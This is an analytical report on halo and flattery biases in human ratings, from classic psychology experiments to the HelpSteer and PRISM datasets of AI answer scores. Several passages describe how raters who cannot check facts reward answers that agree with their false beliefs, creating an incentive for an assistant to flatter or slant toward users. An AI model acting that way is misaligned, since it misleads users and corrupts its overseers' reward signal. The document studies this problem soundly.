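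One reason warnings about the halo effect may do little is that people think the warnings are about somebody else. When Nisbett and Wilson explained the effect to the students after the lecturer experiment, the students were unperturbed, probably because each assumed that it applied to the others.

Even a rater who takes the warning seriously doesn't know how much to correct. Suppose she has given a pleasant answer 5 for accuracy. She can't tell from reading it whether its pleasantness added two points or none. If she takes a point off every pleasant answer to be safe, she will underrate those she had judged correctly. She might also spread out her marks so that they look more independent, which would lower the correlation between criteria without making any single mark more accurate.

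Nisbett and Wilson applied their findings to blind review and conflict-of-interest rules. They advised being suspicious when people say they can judge independently, even if those people are honest. On that view, removing the photograph is better than asking the marker to ignore it.

### The dispute over workplace ratings

Halo mattered to employers because they promote and pay people based on managers' ratings. An early textbook, *Procedures in employment psychology*, listed the absence of halo among its criteria for good ratings. For decades, many researchers used the same criterion and took high correlations between a manager's marks as a sign that the ratings were flawed.

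Cooper's review *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981) describes several sources of such correlations. A manager may have seen too little of an employee's work to judge each quality, and so rely on an overall view. That view may also outweigh what she did see. The criteria may be too vague to keep apart, or she may lack the knowledge or motivation to try. Her memory may lose some details and add others that fit the overall view. Some of the correlation may also be true halo. The corresponding remedies are to watch more of the work, define criteria by concrete behaviour, train the raters, and average the ratings of several people. Simply Psychology's *Halo Effect* still gives concrete scales and multiple raters as the two standard countermeasures. Cooper did not expect such measures to remove illusory halo entirely.

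Others doubted that halo was always an error. Bingham had already published *Halo, Invalid and Valid* in 1939. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) documented how inconsistently researchers defined and measured the supposed rating errors. Some measures of halo use the correlation between criteria across many employees, while others use the spread of one employee's marks. Under the second kind, a worker who gets 5 for everything counts as evidence of halo even if he deserves every 5.

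Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), whose review proposed the moratorium on halo indices, thought that all the main elements of the standard picture were wrong or problematic. They argued that researchers had not managed to separate true halo from illusory halo, and that the consequences of halo errors were often unclear. The second claim is more surprising, because a rater who lets one quality influence the mark for another would seem to be less accurate.

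When a manager rates each quality only on the evidence for that quality, her ratings can correlate less strongly than the qualities themselves do. Suppose diligence and skill each have a variance of 1 among some employees and correlate at 0.5. The manager sees only a little of each quality, so her evidence for each contains independent noise, also with a variance of 1. Her ratings then correlate with the truth at 0.71, but with each other at only 0.25, because the noise halves the correlation.

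She can do better by letting the evidence on skill influence her mark for diligence. For diligence, the most accurate linear estimate gives a weight of 0.47 to the evidence on diligence and 0.13 to the evidence on skill, and for skill the weights are swapped. Her ratings now correlate with the truth at 0.73. They also correlate with each other at 0.69, well above the real 0.5, so she is a worse rater by the usual index, even though each of her marks is more accurate.

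In a 1987 article on errors and mistakes in social judgement, Funder argued that an error in the laboratory may not be an inaccuracy in a larger sense. He quoted Donald Campbell, co-inventor of the multitrait-multimethod matrix, who in 1959 expected many errors to turn out to be part of generally useful psychological processes.

Halo helps the manager only because diligence and skill go together among the employees she rates. If she keeps the same weights when rating employees among whom the two correlate at −0.2, her accuracy falls to 0.66, below the 0.71 she would get by rating each quality separately. A rater who has learned that agreeable answers are usually right faces the same problem when she scores answers to a batch of questions from users with false beliefs.

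### How much do managers inflate the correlations?

In *Is There a General Factor in Ratings of Job Performance?*, Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) pooled ninety years of studies to try to measure the inflation. They treated each rater as a separate method, as Campbell and Fiske had allowed, and compared correlations within one rater's marks with correlations between different raters' marks.

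Suppose, for example, that two supervisors' marks for diligence correlate at .50, and so do their marks for skill. Suppose also that one supervisor's marks for diligence correlate at .30 with the other's marks for skill. Dividing .30 by .50 corrects for the supervisors' disagreement and gives a correlation of .60 between diligence and skill. Within a single supervisor's marks, the two correlate at .64. If those marks have a reliability of .80, dividing .64 by .80 gives a corrected correlation of .80. The supervisor has inflated the correlation by a third, from .60 to .80.

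Viswesvaran and his colleagues found that halo inflated the correlations between supervisors' ratings of different qualities by 33 per cent. For ratings by workers' peers, the inflation was 63 per cent. After they had allowed for halo and three other sources of measurement error, a large general factor still accounted for 60 per cent of the total variance. On these figures, both sides of the dispute were partly right. Good qualities at work do go together to a considerable extent, but raters exaggerate how closely they are related.

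However, this comparison, like others between raters, cannot detect a halo that all the raters share, so the 33 per cent is best read as a lower bound. Such shared mistakes are plausible. Mays Business School's *‘Beauty bias’ strongly shapes who we view as leaders* describes a meta-analysis in which looks predicted who is seen as a leader better than gender, personality or IQ did, across different contexts and cultures, but had no effect on actual leadership ability.

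### From people to text

A manager writing an annual review has to remember a year's work, and much of the halo in her ratings might come from filling gaps in her memory. A person scoring an AI answer can reread it. In the calculation above, if the noise in the evidence falls from 1 to 0.1, the best estimate of diligence gives the evidence on skill a weight of only 0.05, and the gain in accuracy almost disappears. A rater who can check each statement in an answer therefore has very little reason to let its manner influence the accuracy score. But a rater who doesn't know the subject, such as pharmacology, may be unable to check the statements, which puts her closer to the manager's position even with the full text in front of her.

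However, having the material to hand may not remove the bias. The men in Landy and Sigall's experiment had an essay to judge and were still swayed by a photograph. In *Correlational bias in observer ratings* (Berman and Kenny, 1976), people rated others on several traits either immediately or after a delay. Raters' assumptions about which traits go together biased both sets of ratings. The bias seemed to be the same size both times, and it was constant whether the actual correlation between the traits was high or low. This rules out fading memory as the whole explanation, but it doesn't quite reproduce an annotator's situation, because rating someone immediately is not the same as rating with the evidence in view.

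Blind marking would have solved the problem with the photograph, which was separate from the essay. But a developer who removed the tone from an AI answer before scoring it would risk changing its claims too, because tone is part of the answer.

The lecturer experiment also differs from the case of the agreeing answer because it varied the instructor's warmth, not his agreement with the raters. In the warm interview, he was friendly and spoke respectfully of students' intelligence and motives. Since the raters were students, he was mildly flattering people like them. But they had not told him their opinions, so he had none to endorse or correct.

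## Studies of agreement, flattery and perceived competence

In 1961 the psychologist Donn Byrne published an experiment, later repeated in many forms, on whether people like strangers who share their opinions. Each student filled in a questionnaire about her own attitudes, then read one that another student had supposedly completed. The experimenter had actually filled in the second questionnaire, either to match the student's attitudes or to contradict them. She never saw or heard the stranger, so she had only the opinions on the page to go on.

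### Strangers who share our opinions

*Predicting interpersonal attraction toward strangers presented in three different stimulus modes*, one of the later experiments, describes the usual rating form. The experimenters told students the study was about the accuracy of interpersonal judgements. The students rated the stranger's intelligence, knowledge of current events, morality and adjustment, then said how much they would like the stranger and enjoy working with them. Only the last two ratings, each on a seven-point scale, counted towards the attraction score.

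This research is best known for its results on liking, but students also rated like-minded strangers as more intelligent, better informed about current events, more moral and better adjusted. The rating for current events is the closest to an accuracy score, because knowledge of the news is a matter of fact. Real differences between the strangers can't explain the result, because the experimenters invented the strangers and decided whether each would agree with the student.

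Another experiment was closer to marking a piece of work. Observers watched a man perform a task in which he supposedly received electric shocks for wrong answers. He was working with the experimenters and performed the same way for everyone, but observers who believed he shared their attitudes rated his performance significantly more favourably. They also tended to think the shocks hurt him more, which looks more like sympathy than a judgment of his ability.

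Agreement raised both liking and perceived competence in these experiments, so the results can't show whether liking raised the competence ratings or the students took agreement itself as a sign of intelligence.

### When agreement is a reason to trust

Someone who has thought about a question has some reason to believe her own answer, and so some reason to think well of a person who reaches the same one. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies this to news. In their model, a consumer who doesn't know how good a source is, and who follows Bayes' rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, will infer that the source is better when its reports match what she already expected.

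Suppose a question has two possible answers. A rater is 80 per cent sure of hers, and she is right with that probability. A good source is right 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 60 per cent, and she thinks that she is equally likely to be dealing with either. A good source agrees with her when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which makes 0.74 in total. The same sum for a poor source gives 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule,

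P(good, if it agrees) = 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.56) ≈ 0.57

P(good, if it disagrees) = 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.44) ≈ 0.37

Disagreement moves her estimate further from 0.50 than agreement does, because she expected agreement. One agreement adds little, but ten in a row on separate questions would raise the probability that the source is good to 0.94.

The probability that the answer itself is right changes much more than these figures for the source. The source agrees with the rater in 65 of 100 cases, and both are right in 60 of those, so an agreeing answer is correct with probability 0.92, compared with 0.43 for a disagreeing answer. Most of that gap comes from the rater's confidence in her own belief, which would have given 0.80 and 0.20 without any information about the source.

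A rater who believes that antibiotics kill viruses, and who cannot check the facts, should give a high accuracy score to a false answer that agrees with her and a middling score to a true one that doesn't. She has made no mistake in reasoning, but her scores would look much like those of a rater who scored the first answer higher because she liked it.

Byrne's results fit this account and a halo from liking equally well, but the two accounts lead to different predictions for a rater who is only 50 per cent sure of her belief. Good and poor sources are equally likely to agree with her, so under this account agreement should not affect her trust in a source. With a halo from liking, agreement could still raise her trust.

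The calculation assumes that the source reaches its answer independently of hers. A flatterer, who repeats whatever she believes, breaks that assumption. If one third of sources are good, one third poor and one third flatterers, agreement slightly lowers the probability that the source is good:

| Sources the rater might face | P(good) beforehand | After agreement | After disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
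| Half good, half poor | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| A third each good, poor and flattering | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

Disagreement now counts in a source's favour, because a flatterer never disagrees. But allowing for flatterers changes the accuracy marks much less. An agreeing answer is still correct with probability 0.87, and a disagreeing one with probability 0.43. A rater can therefore rightly distrust a source that always agrees with her and still overrate its answers whenever she is wrong.

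Gentzkow and Shapiro mainly study how this inference affects the news. In their model, firms slant their reports towards customers' existing beliefs to build a reputation for quality, even though this can leave everyone in the market worse off. Firms slant less when customers receive independent evidence of the truth. Training an assistant on scores from raters who can't check its answers creates a similar incentive.

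### Flattery works best on its target

Psychologists study flattery as a form of ingratiation, the use of praise, agreement, favours and similar tactics to win someone's liking. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled the research on these tactics. The tactics had a small positive effect on evaluations of performance and a significantly stronger one on liking. Raters who come to like an ingratiator do not seem to raise their evaluation of that person's work by as much. The effects also varied with the tactic, how transparent it seemed, and whether the person judging was its target or an onlooker.

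In structured job interviews, Levashina and colleagues (2014) found that tactics focused on the interviewer correlated at 0.13 with ratings, compared with 0.26 for self-promotion. A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in ratings. Some of that could be true halo, because an applicant who is good at pleasing an interviewer may also be good with customers.

The difference between targets and onlookers matters for AI because a user is the target of an assistant's compliments, while an annotator is only an onlooker. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Roos Vonk attributes this difference to self-esteem. Someone who is told she is clever would like it to be true, and doubting the speaker would mean discounting the compliment. An onlooker has no such motive to believe it, so he is quicker to question the speaker's sincerity and tends to rate the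 flatterer less favourably than the target does.

Vanity may not be the whole explanation. A woman who already thinks she is clever has reason to trust someone who calls her clever, because the compliment matches her own opinion. The rater above had the same reason to trust a source that agreed with her. The onlooker may lack this reason, having no prior opinion of the woman.

In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta studied people who see someone else receive a compliment that seems sincere. On reflection, these onlookers may think well of the person who gave it, but their spontaneous reaction is less favourable because they compare themselves with the person who received it. An annotator who spends the day reading praise for other people might therefore mark down answers that contain it, for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

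An experiment with annotators may therefore underestimate how much praise affects users' scores. The difference between annotators and users is less clear for agreement, because an answer that agrees with a user's false belief also agrees with any annotator who shares that belief.

### Harsh critics who seem clever

Teresa Amabile's "Brilliant but Cruel" (1983) is the best-known evidence that pleasing people can lower their opinion of one's competence, contrary to what the evidence above suggests. As Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes the two experiments, Amabile edited book reviews from the *New York Times* to be either positive or negative. Participants rated the reviewers' intelligence and competence, and thought the negative reviewers smarter. They also found the negative reviewers significantly less likeable, according to her abstract, which is quoted in the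 blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*.

The kind reviewers were better liked, but the harsh ones were rated more intelligent, so liking does not raise every rating. Readers may think that finding faults takes more skill than giving praise, or that a critic who is willing to be unpopular must have a reason. Either way, readers seem to have taken harshness as a sign of competence, so the reviewers' manner still affected another score, but in the opposite direction from what liking would predict.

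Amabile's readers, however, saw criticism of somebody else's book and had nothing at stake. An annotator is in the same position when reading an assistant's blunt comments on a stranger's business plan, but the stranger might be less impressed by the comments. The experiments also varied how kind the reviewer was to an author, not whether the reviewer agreed with the reader, so they don't contradict Byrne's results.

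A critic can also seem intelligent without being right. In a chapter of *A Festschrift for Teresa Amabile*, Justin Berg offers initial evidence that optimism and benevolence may make people more accurate at evaluating creative ideas. If so, readers who trust the harsher critic are sometimes trusting the less accurate one.

The same motive could affect the people giving the scores. Progress Focused describes a companion article in which people's ratings became more critical when they thought their audience had higher status than they did. Annotators who know an expert will review their work might mark everything down a little to seem discerning. That would lower the average score without necessarily changing which answers they favour.

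### When the warmer of two seems less able

Amabile's participants rated two reviewers and so could compare them, which seems to matter a good deal. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) gave people lists of things that members of two invented groups had done. One group's behaviours showed high competence and the other's showed low competence, but neither group's behaviours were clearly warm or cold. Participants rated the competent group as colder. In another experiment the lists differed in warmth instead, and participants rated the warmer group as less competent.

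Psychologists call this the compensation effect. When people compare two targets, they tend to rate the warmer one as less competent and the more competent one as less warm. The behaviours themselves do not explain the effect, because when Judd and colleagues tested them beforehand, people rated the more competent behaviours as slightly warmer too, which is the ordinary halo pattern. The halo also returned when each participant read about only one group, as those who read about the competent group rated it as warmer than others rated the incompetent one.

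In *You want to appear competent?*, Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt (2009) described two groups to 79 American students, who rated each on a scale from −4 to 4. The competent group scored 2.89 for competence when it was cold and the other group was warm and incompetent, but only 1.99 when it was warm and the other group was cold and incompetent. The descriptions contained the same balance of competent and incompetent behaviours both times, so being warm lowered the group's competence score by nearly a point.

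A competence rating can also depend on what was rated just before it. In *Competence and warmth in context* (Kervyn, Yzerbyt and colleagues, 2008), Belgian students rated their own country's competence at 5.08 out of 7 after rating Italy, which they saw as warm, and at 4.30 after rating Germany, which they saw as competent. Simple contrast could explain that difference, since many countries would look less competent beside Germany. Better evidence for compensation comes from the second experiment, in which students who rated Brazil or Japan as warmer tended to rate Canada as more competent.

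It is unclear how much of this applies to a single author or answer. According to In-Mind's *Social Judgment*, people usually show a halo effect when they judge individuals and a trade-off between warmth and competence when they judge whole groups. But Judd and colleagues also found the trade-off between pairs of individuals. Kervyn de Meerendré, Yzerbyt and Judd (2010) conclude in *Compensation between warmth and competence* that it doesn't occur in comparisons on just any two dimensions, so it does seem to be specific to warmth and competence. A trade-off between accuracy and tone is therefore more plausible than one between, say, accuracy and length.

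A cold person can seem more competent than a warm one even without an explicit comparison. In *An advantage of appearing mean or lazy*, Kervyn, Bergsieker and colleagues (2016) had 80 students read about one man, described with five adjectives. One was always "industrious", and the other four were either warm, such as "good-natured", or cold, such as "disagreeable". On a nine-point scale, the cold man scored 6.70 for competence and the warm man 6.13, a gap of 0.60 standard deviations in the opposite direction from a halo effect. The researchers suggest that readers silently compare such a person with people in general. Their cold man was very cold, though, and an assistant's reply will rarely be that unpleasant.

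### Marking answers alone or in pairs

Suppose two answers correctly tell a user that antibiotics will not help her cold, one warmly and the other curtly. If each rater marks only one answer, the usual halo pattern predicts a higher accuracy mark for the warm one. If each rater sees both and marks them for accuracy and tone, compensation predicts that the curt one may get the higher accuracy mark. The facts are identical, so both differences would be errors. A developer who combined scores from the two formats might find no average difference and wrongly conclude that tone had not affected the accuracy marks.

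The order of the questions may matter as much as the pairing. In *The complexity of relations between dimensions of social perception* (2019), Judd, Garcia-Marques and Yzerbyt asked people to rate the warmth and intelligence of 50 strangers from photographs with neutral expressions. In one study, 68 people rated all the faces on one trait, then all of them on the other. Each extra point in a face's average intelligence rating went with 0.43 points more warmth. In a second study, 33 people rated each face on both traits before moving to the next, and each extra point for intelligence went with 0.38 points less warmth.

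Both studies used the same photographs, so the true relation between the traits was the same in both, and at least one set of ratings must have distorted it. A simple correlation would have missed much of this. In the second study, people who rated everyone as more intelligent also rated everyone as warmer. This offset the trade-off between warmth and intelligence across faces, so the two traits seemed unrelated when all the ratings were pooled.

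This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prevent halo by scoring one criterion at a time. The relation was positive when these raters scored in separate passes and negative when they used a shared form. The evidence is weak, because the samples were small and the researchers did not assign people at random between the two studies. The raters also saw little more than a face, and they would have less need to guess if they had a whole answer to read.

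Showing answers in pairs should change the effect of agreement differently from the effect of warmth. Suppose the rater who is 80 per cent sure of her belief and can't check it sees an agreeing answer and a correcting one together. If she has no reason to trust either source more, the two answers cancel out and her confidence stays the same, so she gives the agreeing answer a 0.80 probability of being correct and the correction 0.20. When she saw each answer alone, the figures were 0.92 and 0.43. The gap grows from 0.49 to 0.60, so a side-by-side comparison makes the problem worse for this rater.

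The second answer might also help her in practice, because it shows her that there is a dispute and may explain why antibiotics don't work on viruses or prompt her to look the matter up. An experimenter could find out which effect is larger by having some raters score the answers in pairs and others score the same answers alone.

Scores for candour may not rise and fall with scores for accuracy. Psychologists usually count trustworthiness as part of warmth, so a rater comparing two answers might mark the warmer one down for accuracy and up for candour. She would then seem to have judged the two criteria independently, even if the answers were equally accurate and equally candid.

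## Correlations between criteria in AI preference datasets

Nvidia has published two datasets in which people scored AI answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. The two scores correlated at 0.85 in the first dataset and 0.94 in the second. These high correlations suggest that separate scores may not keep people's judgement of the facts apart from their judgement of the whole answer. But correct answers usually are more helpful, so the scores would correlate to some extent even without a halo effect.

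### How annotators marked the answers

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes the first dataset. An Nvidia model wrote four answers to each of about 10,000 prompts, many of which asked it to summarise, rewrite or extract something from a supplied text. About 200 annotators in the United States passed an English test and a training course, then marked the answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer got its marks from one annotator, who judged it independently of the other answers to the same prompt.

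*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) changed most of this. Nearly all its 10,681 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and each prompt had two answers. The answers came from several generations of Nvidia models, a Mistral model, and some human writers. About 1,000 annotators took part, and at least three marked each answer. Each annotator marked the two answers to a prompt one after the other, so that the marks would better reflect the difference between them.

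The correlations with helpfulness were:

| Criterion | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Neither dataset scores warmth or agreement with the user, so neither can directly show whether these qualities affect correctness scores. The scores do show that annotators rarely separated correctness from helpfulness. The published figures for HelpSteer2 imply that the difference between an answer's two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.43 points, on a scale whose top and bottom are four points apart. A developer who weighted the two scores separately in a reward would therefore come close to counting one score twice.

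### Does correctness make an answer helpful?

People who ask a question usually want a correct answer, so much of the correlation may be true halo. Wang and colleagues read it this way. They suggest that correctness became a better predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because stronger models had made nearly all the answers coherent, leaving factual accuracy as the main difference between good and bad answers.

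The figures from the first dataset don't fit this explanation well. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7 per cent of the variation in helpfulness there (0.8525 squared), and Wang and colleagues report that correctness and the other three criteria together account for 73.0 per cent. So once we know an answer's mark for correctness, its mark for coherence barely improves our prediction of its helpfulness. For this to hold, correctness and coherence must correlate at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Holding coherence constant would have lowered the correlation between correctness and helpfulness to about 0.74, because coherence also shares much of the variation those two marks have in common.

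A wider spread of correctness marks accounts for about half of the rise in the correlation between helpfulness and correctness. The standard deviation grew from 0.99 in HelpSteer to 1.27 in HelpSteer2, whose answers came from a wider range of models. A wider spread raises a correlation even if annotators mark in the same way. If helpfulness had followed correctness just as it did in HelpSteer, the wider spread would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90. Using several annotators for each answer probably accounts for some of the rest, because it reduces noise in the marks.

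### Criteria that overlap by definition

The annotators' instructions also link the correctness and helpfulness scores. In HelpSteer, a correct answer must contain no mistakes and cover everything the prompt asked for. One worked example asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. An answer that copies the passage's first sentence gets 1 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness. The sentence is true, so the answer would score near the top on accuracy as this report defines it. HelpSteer2 kept this broad definition of correctness and described helpfulness as an "overall quality rating", which has to take correctness into account.

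An annotator who follows these instructions perfectly will therefore produce correlated scores even without a halo effect. It is unclear how strong that correlation would be, because nobody has a set of perfectly scored answers to compare with the real scores.

The instructions also differ on which criterion covers an answer that fails to address a false premise in the prompt. In HelpSteer2, annotators could tick a box for this failure when marking correctness. An answer that went along with our user's plan to take antibiotics for her cold should lose points there, even if it said nothing false. In the later *HelpSteer3-Preference* by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), the matching box is under coherence, and annotators should tick it only if the failure makes the answer confusing or misleading. But the same guidelines put false premises under correctness when they explain how to choose between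 two answers. A developer who compared correctness marks across these datasets could mistake the effect of a changed annotation form for a real difference in the answers.

### Errors that travel together

Disagreement between annotators gives some evidence that they merge the criteria. In the final version of HelpSteer2, two annotators' marks for the same answer had a weighted kappa (roughly, a correlation) of about 0.79 for both correctness and helpfulness. Averaging three annotators' marks would raise the reliability to about 0.92 for each criterion.

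Random errors weaken correlations. If annotators' errors on correctness were unrelated to their errors on helpfulness, the averaged marks for the two could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if the underlying qualities were identical. The observed correlation is 0.94, so an annotator who gives an answer a higher correctness mark than her colleagues do also tends to give it a higher helpfulness mark. The excess over 0.92 is small and the calculation is rough, but the true ceiling is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues kept the three annotators who agreed most with one another, which makes the marks look more reliable than they are.

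A halo effect would produce correlated errors in correctness and helpfulness scores, but so would following the instructions. An annotator who thinks that antibiotics kill viruses will overrate the correctness of an answer that agrees with her. She should then overrate its helpfulness too, because the definition of helpfulness includes correctness. With a halo effect, she would instead rate the answer as more correct because she liked it, but the correlation between the scores would be the same.

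The quality checks might even worsen a halo effect that most annotators share. When the first three annotators' marks for helpfulness differed by more than two points, two more people marked the answer, and the researchers kept the three sets of marks that agreed best. Suppose two annotators give the agreeing answer about antibiotics a 3, and a third, who knows some pharmacology, gives it a 0. If the two additional annotators also like the answer, the researchers discard the only sound mark. Wang and colleagues' vendor also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Such rules are sensible when errors are careless and independent, as many surely were, since agreement on helpfulness began at only 0.47, but they don't correct errors that most annotators share.

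HelpSteer offers a rough check on what its correctness marks measure. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write answers at requested levels of each criterion, then repeated the training with one criterion left out at a time. They tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that measures factual accuracy. The version trained on all the criteria scored 0.561. Leaving out correctness lowered the score to 0.547, but leaving out verbosity lowered it further, to 0.522. Leaving out helpfulness raised it to 0.575, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that training for helpfulness can reduce accuracy somewhat.

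If the correctness marks were the main source of factual information, leaving them out should have done the most damage. Some of these differences could be due to chance, and the other marks may carry much of the same information. Still, the results are little evidence that the "correctness" mark measures only whether an answer is true.

### What annotators say when asked for reasons

*HelpSteer3-Preference* returned to holistic scores. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers, saying which was better and by how much. They also justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. The final dataset has 40,476 comparisons, and Wang and colleagues searched the justifications for words linked to each of the five HelpSteer criteria:

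| Words about | Share of justifications |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.5% |
| Correctness | 49.4% |
| Verbosity | 31.2% |
| Helpfulness | 16.5% |
| Complexity | 9.2% |

For questions on science, technology and mathematics, the share mentioning correctness rose to 62.4 per cent. This may overstate how often annotators attended to the facts, because the list of words for correctness again covers much more than truth. It includes "complete", "missing" and "understand" as well as "accurate" and "wrong". There is no list for tone, so an annotator's remark that one answer was kinder, or took the user's side, would not count towards any of the five.

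Annotators had little encouragement to write that an answer had charmed them. The guidelines told them to rank answers by overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and to avoid first-person statements such as "I think that". Someone who was charmed by an answer would need to justify the choice in the guidelines' terms. Annotators do seem to cite what the guidelines tell them to look for. Justifications for choices about code mentioned verbosity more often than others did, and Wang and colleagues think this is because the guidelines for code asked whether the answer included enough comments.

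The share of justifications that mention a criterion also depends on how much people write. Justifications in an earlier Nvidia collection were more than twice as long, and 67.7 per cent of them mentioned correctness. Given their length, the higher share does not necessarily mean that those annotators cared more about accuracy.

Even a sincere justification may not identify what caused the choice. Most of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's lecturer experiment denied that liking the lecturer had affected their other ratings, so they would presumably have left this influence out of any written justification. The HelpSteer3 annotators had one advantage over those students, because they were encouraged in their guidelines to check claims online, though it is unclear how many did.

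### What users rewarded in PRISM

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, to compare people's ratings with measurable features of the answers. The participants were paid, but they wrote their own prompts, so they count as users in this report. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the user rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people.

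Chen and colleagues computed twelve features from the text of each answer, such as its length and the number of phrases that refuse a request. They then estimated how the rating changed with each feature, comparing answers to the same prompt and allowing for the other features, the model that wrote the answer and its position on the screen. Some of the results, in rating points for an increase of one standard deviation in the feature, were:

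| Feature of the answer | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Similarity to the user's self-description | +0.83 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Density of information | −0.51 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

After each conversation, users also rated their chosen answer on seven attributes, including whether it was "factual and informative". Of the twelve features, length best predicted this rating. Answers that were one standard deviation longer, relative to the others the user had seen, were rated 0.09 standard deviations higher. When only the chosen answer's length was used, with controls for the prompt, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. The corresponding differences for density of information were 0.01 and zero.

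Users may be mistaking length for accuracy here, but the evidence is limited. Density here means the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, so an answer full of invented statistics would count as dense. The item also asked about being informative as well as factual, and at the same density a longer answer contains more information in total, so users could reasonably give it a higher mark. Chen and colleagues had no fact-checks to show whether the longer answers were also more accurate.

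Before their conversations, users rated the importance of "factual and informative" responses at 88.7 out of 100 on average. Those who put factuality further above their other priorities gave length about the same weight in their ratings as everyone else (a difference of −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.36), and they gave no more weight to dense answers. So an annotator's sincere concern for accuracy may not do much to protect her ratings from the influence of length, at least when she has to judge accuracy from the answer alone.

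The trained annotators in HelpSteer2 seem to have been less impressed by length, since the number of characters in an answer correlated with helpfulness at only 0.08. The two figures are not directly comparable, because HelpSteer2's is a raw correlation across different prompts, whereas Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt. The answers they compared were also short, with a median of 57 words, so extra length may have meant a fuller explanation and not just padding. But the HelpSteer2 guidelines also defined verbosity in detail as a separate criterion, and marking a quality separately might reduce its effect on the other marks. If that happened here, a separate mark for warmth could help too, although these data cannot test it.

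### Praise, agreement and ratings

The result for validation phrases is the most relevant to flattery. Chen and colleagues counted set expressions such as "great question", "I completely understand" and "you are right". An extra standard deviation of these phrases went with a score 0.09 points higher on a scale of 1 to 100, which is practically nothing. The phrases must also have been weakly linked to perceived factuality, because no feature was more strongly linked to it than length. In the comparison between answers, that limits the phrases' link to about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction.

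An average near zero could hide two groups, one that enjoys praise and one that dislikes it. Using their main model of individual differences, Chen and colleagues found no sign of this for validation phrases, although they found clear differences in how much people rewarded length. Another method with fewer assumptions gave a range too wide to settle the question.

A few stock phrases made little difference to how people rated answers from late-2023 models, but I don't think this test is strong enough to conclude that flattery doesn't affect ratings. Counting phrases doesn't distinguish a compliment from a pleasantry, or agreement with a truth from agreement with a mistake. "Absolutely" counts as validation even in "absolutely not". An answer can also flatter someone without using any phrase on the list, by treating a poor plan as a sound one. And because the analysis removes each model's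 average rating, it cannot detect any advantage that a model gained by flattering everybody.

The feature closest to agreement is the similarity between an answer and the user's self-description, as measured by a language model. In the opening exchange, greater similarity was associated with 0.83 extra points. This association disappeared later in the conversation, when users chose between two answers from the same model. Similarity is also a poor measure of agreement, because an answer that contradicts a vegetarian about nutrition will still resemble her self-description more than an answer about cars does.

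Chen and colleagues list a preference for answers that agree with the user among the known biases in ratings, citing *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* by Sharma, Tong and colleagues. But a preference is an overall score, so it doesn't show whether the preferred answers also seemed more accurate.

### One impression or seven?

PRISM's seven attributes also provide evidence on whether people judge criteria separately. Chen and colleagues averaged the scores that each model's chosen answers received on each attribute. Across the 21 models, the correlation between attributes averaged 0.92. Models that users rated highly for factuality almost always got high ratings for fluency, creativity and helpfulness too.

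These are averages for models, so they do not show that any single user gave the same score seven times. The 0.92 could reflect true halo, since better models tend to be better at most things. It could also reflect a tendency, shared by all the users, to let their opinion on one criterion affect their scores on others, which averaging would not remove.

After Chen and colleagues subtracted the element common to the attributes, the remaining information specific to each attribute still predicted ratings, although less strongly. Users who said that an attribute mattered especially to them gave relatively higher ratings to models that other people had found strong on that attribute. This pattern disappeared when the researchers deliberately mismatched the attributes, pairing a user's concern for one with the models' marks for another.

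The researchers also split the users into two halves and checked whether both halves judged the same models to be more factual, or less, than their general quality would suggest. The halves' results correlated at 0.72, the highest figure for any of the seven attributes, so these users meant something more specific by "factual" than "good". Their judgments were not necessarily accurate, though, because a model that reliably wrote long, confident answers could have seemed factual to both halves. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which assertive answers seemed more factual than they were.

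Individual users also distinguished between attributes when they explained their choices. They rated how much each attribute had mattered in choosing the answer, and these ratings were much more closely associated with their view of the same attribute than with their view of the others. For factuality, the association was 0.47 with perceived factuality and 0.04 on average with the other six. The two figures would have been much closer if each user had merged everything into one impression. But users gave their reasons and perceptions in the same sitting, in nearly the same words, and may have tried to be consistent.

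### Marks for the winner only

PRISM users rated the seven attributes only for the opening answer they liked best, and only after the conversation had ended. By then they might have had several more exchanges, and a pleasant conversation could have made them remember the first answer more favorably. The ratings were also high, averaging 79 out of 100 for factuality, which leaves less room to see differences.

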